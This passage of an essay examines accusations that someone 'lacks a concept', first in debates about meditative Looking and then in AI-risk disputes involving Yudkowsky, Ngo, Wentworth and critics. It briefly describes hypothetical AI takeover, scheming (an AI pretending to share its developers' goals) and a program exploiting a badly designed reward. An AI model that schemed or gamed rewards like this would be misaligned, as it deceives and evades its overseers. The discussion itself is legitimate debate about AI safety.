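Valentine did list benefits, saying that he could cut through confusion more easily, had repaired his relationship with an ex he had treated badly, and could function well for 36 hours or more when he needed to. Achmiz answered that these claims were vague and came only from Valentine, and that nobody knew how the ex saw things. Valentine had expected his list to sound strange. He compared his position to being the only person who understands mathematical proof, while everyone else asks him to show its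 usefulness in terms they already know. But a teacher can show beginners the usefulness of proof fairly well by giving them some convincing false proofs and letting them run into trouble.

Another commenter compared Looking to whistling or wiggling your ears, which nobody can teach in words alone. Achmiz agreed that such skills are hard to explain, but pointed out that anyone who hears a whistle knows the whistler can do something unusual. One reader said that most of the benefits Valentine described already seemed to match how they differed from the average person, and asked how Valentine could tell someone born enlightened from someone with a shallow imitation.

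In March 2018 Kaj Sotala tried to explain Looking plainly in *My attempt to explain Looking, insight meditation, and enlightenment in non-mysterious terms*. After talking to Valentine, he had concluded that he knew how to Look. He began with cognitive fusion, a psychotherapy term for experiencing a thought or emotion as a fact about the world. For instance, someone furious with a partner may be certain that everything is the partner's fault. Sotala took Looking to be the ability to notice earlier steps in your thinking, before they become a conclusion you simply believe.

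Sotala gave the example of once noticing himself think that he couldn't be happy. The thought came with a mental image of a happy person, a cheerful, outgoing young girl, and he had been concluding that he couldn't be happy because he wasn't like her. Once he saw this, he could fix the problem. A reader can understand the example without having meditated, though Sotala agreed that an explanation can't produce the change it describes. A later reviewer on LessWrong thought that his post basically succeeded.

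Sotala also explained why the critics might never get an impressive demonstration. He said enlightened people still feel fear, anger and jealousy but no longer mind having them, so they may behave much as before. He quoted a study of people who reported lasting changes of this kind, and even those closest to them generally did not notice a difference. If he is right, a lack of visible results is weak evidence against enlightenment, though it is a good reason for skeptics not to spend years seeking such results.

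The argument resumed in 2023, when Claybrough, in *jonathan claybrough's shortform*, asked whether meditation had made people worse at explaining themselves. Valentine blamed his timing, saying he had written the post only four months after his insight, before he had learned to teach it. He asked Achmiz what would count as cake for falling in love. Achmiz replied that falling in love is shown to exist because people across many cultures describe it in similar ways, and their descriptions match how others see them behave. He said that whether it is worth having is a separate question. He added that you can try ice cream on a stranger's word because it takes almost no money or effort, which is not true of love or kenshō.

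By then Valentine no longer liked the word "Looking", which he thought sounded pompous. When someone asked for a concrete example, he described what he calls "adding extra". A person can say there is a cup on the table simply to note it, or in a tone that adds, "I keep it there because I take care of myself, which is good." In coaching sessions he listens for that tone and helps people notice the pain behind it. A commenter replied, "This is cake!" and said it was a cake they had tasted before.

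## When one side of an AI-risk debate says the other lacks a concept

People who argue about the dangers of AI seem to rarely use Alexander's phrase. A user of the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do good using evidence and reasoning, praised concept-shaped holes as a useful concept. But the post was about miscommunication in general, and blamed a lot of it on people understanding the same word somewhat differently. In disputes about AI, people usually make the accusation in other words, saying that their opponents lack the security mindset, don't grasp consequentialism, or have the wrong ontology, meaning the set of basic concepts a person or field uses to think about a subject.

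Most of these disputes are about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people want them to pursue. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expects AI much smarter than humans to kill everyone unless someone solves this problem first. If his critics lack a concept they need, their confidence that AI will be safe is weak evidence that it will be. But he would sound the same to them if his concept were empty, so they need evidence beyond his claim that they are missing something.

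### Security mindset

MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* came out in November 2017, the same month as Alexander's post. Yudkowsky wrote it as a fictional dialogue between Coral, a computer security professional, and Amber, a philanthropist who wants a more reliable internet. Coral splits security mindset, a term from the security expert Bruce Schneier, into two skills. The easier one is ordinary paranoia, which means imagining attacks and blocking them, and the harder one is guarding against mistakes in your own assumptions.

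Coral's example is a file of passwords. An ordinary paranoid programmer worries that an attacker might read the file, and hides it in a protected part of the disk. Amber suggests encrypting it and hiding the key somewhere else. But the computer must be able to decrypt the file, so an attacker might steal the key too, or trick the computer into using it. Hiding seven keys is not much better than hiding two, because someone who can read the disk directly can probably get them all.

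Coral would store a one-way hash of each password instead of the password itself. A hash is a string of characters that is easy to compute from the password but practically impossible to turn back into it. When someone logs in, the computer hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored string. A thief who types in a stolen hash fails, because the computer hashes it again and gets something different. Unlike hiding the file, hashing still gives some protection if somebody reads it.

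Amber thinks this is only a cleverer version of her own idea. She has a shallow version of security mindset. She can imagine attacks and block them, and she assumes the term means nothing more. Coral warns her that she may not understand it even after an explanation.

Yudkowsky applies the same thinking to AI. He once discussed measuring how fast an AI was improving, in case it had a breakthrough overnight with nobody watching. The other person thought such fast progress unlikely. Yudkowsky replied that safety shouldn't depend on guessing the speed, and that the system should stop after a fixed amount of improvement and wait for a programmer's approval, even if the improvement took a millisecond.

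A reader who had recently taken a computer security course complained that Yudkowsky was presenting a teachable skill as something you either have or don't. Yudkowsky had quoted Schneier's opinion that the mindset is hard to teach, but Schneier immediately went on to praise a University of Washington course that was trying to teach it. The reader also thought most insecure software comes from companies that lack even ordinary paranoia. One of the reader's employers suffered an attack because an engineer used the standard print function instead of the safe one, a mistake a simple search of the code would have found.

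The reader added that exam scores in the course formed one hump, though you might expect two if people either had the ability or lacked it. This is weak evidence, because height is largely inherited and people still don't divide neatly into tall and short. Yudkowsky also wrote that talent benefits greatly from practice. But he predicted that many people would prove unable to think this way and gave little evidence for it, which someone who had discussed the dialogues with him beforehand conceded.

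Coral helps Amber more by suggesting an exercise than by telling her she may never understand, because the exercise gives Amber something to do, though Coral expects it probably won't work. She suggests that Amber write down the story of why her system is safe, check that it includes every factual assumption, and ask herself whether she believes them. Amber starts with "The login system works to keep out attackers", and Coral stops her because this states what Amber wants to happen. A factual assumption would be "No other program can read this part of the memory", which might turn out to be false. Amber's mistake shows what she has misunderstood, which would have stayed hidden if she had simply agreed with Coral.

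The same reader later turned the charge on Yudkowsky. In a follow-up dialogue, Coral insisted that every exposed part of a secure operating system, and everything it interacts with, must be robust. The reader pointed to Qubes, an operating system that isolates programs from one another so that its security depends mostly on a small core. Anyone can check whether Qubes is a counterexample. The reader also guessed that Yudkowsky hadn't shown even ordinary paranoia about the harm his dialogue might do by making AI safety more political. The person who had discussed this with Yudkowsky said the guess was wrong.

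### Homework exercises and predictions

In 2021 Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, debated AI risk with Yudkowsky in a series of long text chats. Ngo agreed that a highly consequentialist AI would be very dangerous, but he was less sure how much this implied about the AIs that people would build before one existed.

Yudkowsky's concept comes from expected utility theory. For each action, an agent multiplies the value it places on each possible outcome by that outcome's probability, then adds up the results. It takes the action with the highest total. If you value every dollar equally, a 50% chance of $100 is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 to you, so you should prefer it to a certain $40.

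For Yudkowsky, expected utility appears wherever something weighs possible futures and divides its resources among plans accordingly, even if it does no sums. He uses "consequentialism", philosophy's name for a theory of right and wrong, for anything that steers through time toward outcomes. He complained that other people see it only where someone consciously asks what would have a certain consequence.

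When Ngo asked what a person's utility function is defined over, Yudkowsky told him that he would need to do "homework exercises I don't know how to prescribe" to have the concept as Yudkowsky did. Yudkowsky then thought of one, which was to work out, a few dozen times, how to pump money from agents whose choices seemed to violate expected utility.

A simple example is someone who prefers coffee to tea, tea to juice and juice to coffee, and who will pay ten cents to swap a drink for one they like better. If they start with juice, they will pay to swap it for tea, again to swap the tea for coffee, and a third time to swap the coffee for juice. They end up with juice again and thirty cents less. No set of scores could represent these preferences, because coffee would have to score higher than tea, tea higher than juice, and juice higher than coffee.

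Ngo could have done this exercise and seen whether it changed his mind. He would have learned why consistent preferences are useful, but not whether the AIs people build will have them.

Ngo asked for successful predictions instead. Yudkowsky offered the Apollo program, in which creatures that evolution had trained to run around the savanna also went to the moon. He said the theory predicts that people want some things more than others, and that someone barred from making money in one way will look for another. Ngo answered that any theory can fit what we already know, and that people have often overrated theories for fitting it elegantly. Yudkowsky said natural selection and humans were the only two major examples of general optimization to learn from. Ngo thought this made the theory's lack of successful predictions about them a bigger problem.

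Yudkowsky later wrote that Ngo was failing to distinguish theories like Newton's gravity, which led astronomers to Neptune, from abstractions like probability theory, which nobody expects to find a planet. He thought Ngo should ask how we know that a real thing resembles the abstraction. That is a fair correction, but Yudkowsky still has to show that future AIs will resemble his abstraction, expected utility. Ngo considered expected utility well defined only in very limited artificial settings. He said, with some exaggeration, that being asked how it was wrong about AI felt like being asked how fluid dynamics is wrong about the economy.

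Ngo thought he had a reasonable outline of what Yudkowsky meant. Yudkowsky found the idea more compelling than Ngo did, and Ngo couldn't tell whether that was because Yudkowsky understood it better or trusted abstractions more.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, commented that it is extremely frustrating to be told repeatedly that there is a concept you can't see. He then made much the same claim about others, saying that many people have never noticed that some theories keep working in cases quite unlike the ones they came from. He suggested taking physics and economics classes and practicing finding new uses for what they teach. When someone asked what he would count as a nontrivial prediction, he gave one about bacteria.

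A bacterium can often turn substance A into B, and also spend energy to turn B back into A. Wentworth predicted that you could assign a value to each substance, including the ones that carry energy, so that the cell suppresses any reaction that uses up more value than it produces. If A, B and the energy spent have values *a*, *b* and *e*, the first reaction runs only if *b* is at least *a*, and the second only if *a* is at least *b* + *e*. Both conditions can hold only if *e* is zero or less. Since energy is valuable to a cell, the prediction implies that the cell should never run both reactions at once.

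A cell obviously shouldn't waste energy running reactions in a circle. The theory goes further and requires a single set of values to account for all the cell's reactions at a given moment. A biologist could measure which reactions are running and check whether any set of values fits. Wentworth had not seen any results on this. He expected some exceptions, such as cells that burn energy to respond quickly to a change.

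If the prediction failed, Wentworth said, biologists would probably discover that the cell was doing something useful they hadn't understood. Another commenter thought this sounded as if the theory would be upheld either way, and asked which part could prove it wrong. Wentworth answered that this second claim was a prediction too, and that if biologists studied the exception and found nothing new, it would count heavily against expected utility theory. To make this a real test, he would also have to say how long they should look.

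Ngo called the bacteria a very useful example and said that collecting more such examples was one of the most promising ways to bridge the gap between Yudkowsky and everyone else. He had asked for predictions throughout the dialogue, and this was the kind of answer he wanted. But even a successful prediction would be about cells that evolution has shaped, and someone would still have to argue that training shapes AIs in the same way.

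### The charge that there is nothing to understand

Some critics think the problem is the theory, not their understanding of it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that AIs built with methods like today's will have preferences alien to ours, and will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who work at the AI company Mechanize, reply in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that a theory that makes no testable predictions about earlier systems is unfalsifiable in practice.

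Yudkowsky and Soares hold that a chatbot's friendliness is little evidence of its motives, because its developers trained it repeatedly until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that the same reasoning would let you suspect a coworker who brings in homemade cookies of planning to poison the office. This is a weaker objection than it looks, because we have long experience of coworkers, and nobody trained this one repeatedly until they acted friendly.

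The two sides also disagree about what the evidence shows. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases such as the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler" as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues argue that these cases fit a theory of human drives better, since Hitler was human. This argument would be easier to settle if each side had said in advance which behavior it would count as alien.

They make more progress on how training works. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which produced humans who like ice cream. Barnett and colleagues think this misses a basic difference. Evolution can change only the genome, while gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts every connection in a neural network to reduce its errors. They compare gradient descent to raising a child in a culture where everyone considers lending at interest immoral, so that the child predictably comes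 to agree.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter responding to Barnett and colleagues disputed this, arguing that developers choose a measure of error and a rule for updating the network rather than each connection, and that both are simple enough to fit into DNA. Each side says the other has misunderstood something specific, and an outsider can study the question without first accepting either side's view on AI doom.

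Other replies were about what kind of argument should count. One commenter thought that some dangers might appear only in very capable AIs, so a lack of evidence today doesn't refute an argument about them. Another wished Barnett and colleagues had answered a stronger argument than the book's. Someone else replied that if critics improve the argument too much, they are no longer discussing what Yudkowsky and Soares believe.

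In a separate argument about whether predictions of doom are unfalsifiable, one writer imagined people watching a fire close in on a dog. Those who expect the dog to die can prove wrong anyone who says the fire will go out. But if someone says the fire will grow and spare the dog, both sides predict the same thing until the end. The writer concluded that neither of those two theories is more falsifiable than the other. A critic replied that some theories are unfalsifiable whatever you compare them with, such as the theory that the sky may or may not be green. So anyone who calls a theory unfalsifiable should say which rival theory they have in mind and how the two theories' predictions would differ before it is too late.

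People also deserve little credit for a prediction that everyone else would have made. Another commenter on the essay recalled a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded a program for riding a simulated bicycle toward a goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles. The commenter argued that Yudkowsky deserves no special credit for foreseeing that AIs would exploit badly designed rewards, because the field already knew this.

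### New words in an old way of thinking

Ngo later made a charge much like the one he had faced. In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* (2026), he wrote that machine-learning researchers used to think of an AI's goals as something people set through a reward function, a formula that scores the AI's behavior. Even giving an AI an instruction in plain language didn't fit this view, and neither did "situational awareness", safety researchers' term for an AI's knowledge of itself and its situation.

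Then language models appeared that followed instructions and showed signs of situational awareness. Machine-learning researchers adopted both ideas, but Ngo thinks they "shoehorned" them in without most people noticing the confusion. He expects most of these researchers to give confused answers if asked why AIs follow instructions or how situational awareness might develop, though he reports no survey of their answers. Such confusion would mean they had a shallow version of the concept, and Ngo has suggested a way to check for this.

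Ngo also thinks that safety researchers did damage by translating their ideas for outsiders. One translation was "goal misgeneralization", in which an AI learns the wrong lesson from its training. He says the deeper problem is that nobody has clearly defined what the right lesson would be. He now wishes that he and others had paid less attention to how machine-learning researchers think, though he grants that those researchers push people to be more precise. Paying them less attention could protect promising ideas from premature criticism, but it could also protect empty ones.

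Ngo then made the same criticism of his own field. He thinks much of the alignment community is now where machine-learning researchers were in the 2010s, using terms too vague or confused to think with. One of them is "scheming", which usually means that an AI pretends to share its developers' goals while secretly pursuing others. He sees more promise in work on personas, the characters a language model can take on.

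Commenters disagreed on both points. One called the work on personas "unfalsifiable just so stories", while another thought it had probably guided useful experiments on how models generalize. A third said that researchers don't treat scheming as something an AI either does or doesn't do, and named two who had distinguished several kinds. This commenter also saw no reason to halt experiments on honesty until everyone agrees on a definition. Citing those distinctions is a good answer to Ngo, because he can read the work and say what is still confused in it.

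### A listener who couldn't tell

Ada-Maaria Hyvärinen, a data scientist who helped run Finland's effective altruism group, wrote in 2022 about trying to form an opinion on AI risk. She had a degree in machine learning and built AI systems for a living, but she couldn't see why her friends were so worried. For a while she suspected that by "AI" they meant something powerful and dangerous, unlike the limited programs she worked on. She gave up this theory when she saw an advertisement for a safety training course that sounded a lot like her daily work.

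She read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a well-known book on the dangers of advanced AI, and came away taking the risk less seriously. Later, in an AI safety course, she asked people who had worked in machine learning before moving into safety what had convinced them. All three people who fit that description named *Superintelligence*.

During the course, Hyvärinen realized that she had slipped into a role. She used the right slang and spoke of safety as something "we" should work on, and after meetings she was relieved that nobody had noticed. She could keep up a conversation without sharing the experience behind it, like the boy who told his mother that dinner smelled great. But unlike him, she knew something was wrong, so she didn't have a concept-shaped hole in the strict sense.

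She couldn't tell which side was missing something. In the past, when everyone else seemed to behave strangely, either they had been experiencing something she wasn't or the reverse. Her friends often answered her questions with links, which seldom helped. She wanted them to explain their beliefs in their own words. Otherwise, she said, "I don't know if we are even disagreeing or not."

### Making the charge useful

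Anyone who tells another person that they lack a concept should also give them something to try, perhaps an exercise like Coral's or a prediction like Wentworth's. The two can also give each other the paraphrase test.

Ngo and Yudkowsky did some of this. Ngo wrote summaries of their conversations, and Yudkowsky asked for many careful changes of wording. Yudkowsky had said that people should hold their minds open for a miracle. Ngo took "miracle" to mean an event with a negligible chance of happening, so he hadn't read this as practical advice. Yudkowsky meant a hopeful surprise that his model didn't predict, and he wanted people to prepare for one. After they cleared this up, Ngo was much less confident about how far they disagreed.

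Later, when Ngo and Yudkowsky were going in circles about predictions, Soares proposed that they take a break and then each paraphrase the other. Yudkowsky said he would have more trouble than usual because he found "epistemic helplessness" painful to type out. But Ngo had just told him that he wasn't advocating helplessness, and that he wanted Yudkowsky to treat the lack of predictions as a warning sign. Yudkowsky may therefore have had a shallow version of Ngo's view while telling Ngo that Ngo lacked a concept. Paraphrasing might have revealed this, but they moved on to another topic instead of trying it. A later conversation between Rohin Shah and Yudkowsky opened with summaries of the debate, including one by Shah, who had not taken a side in it.
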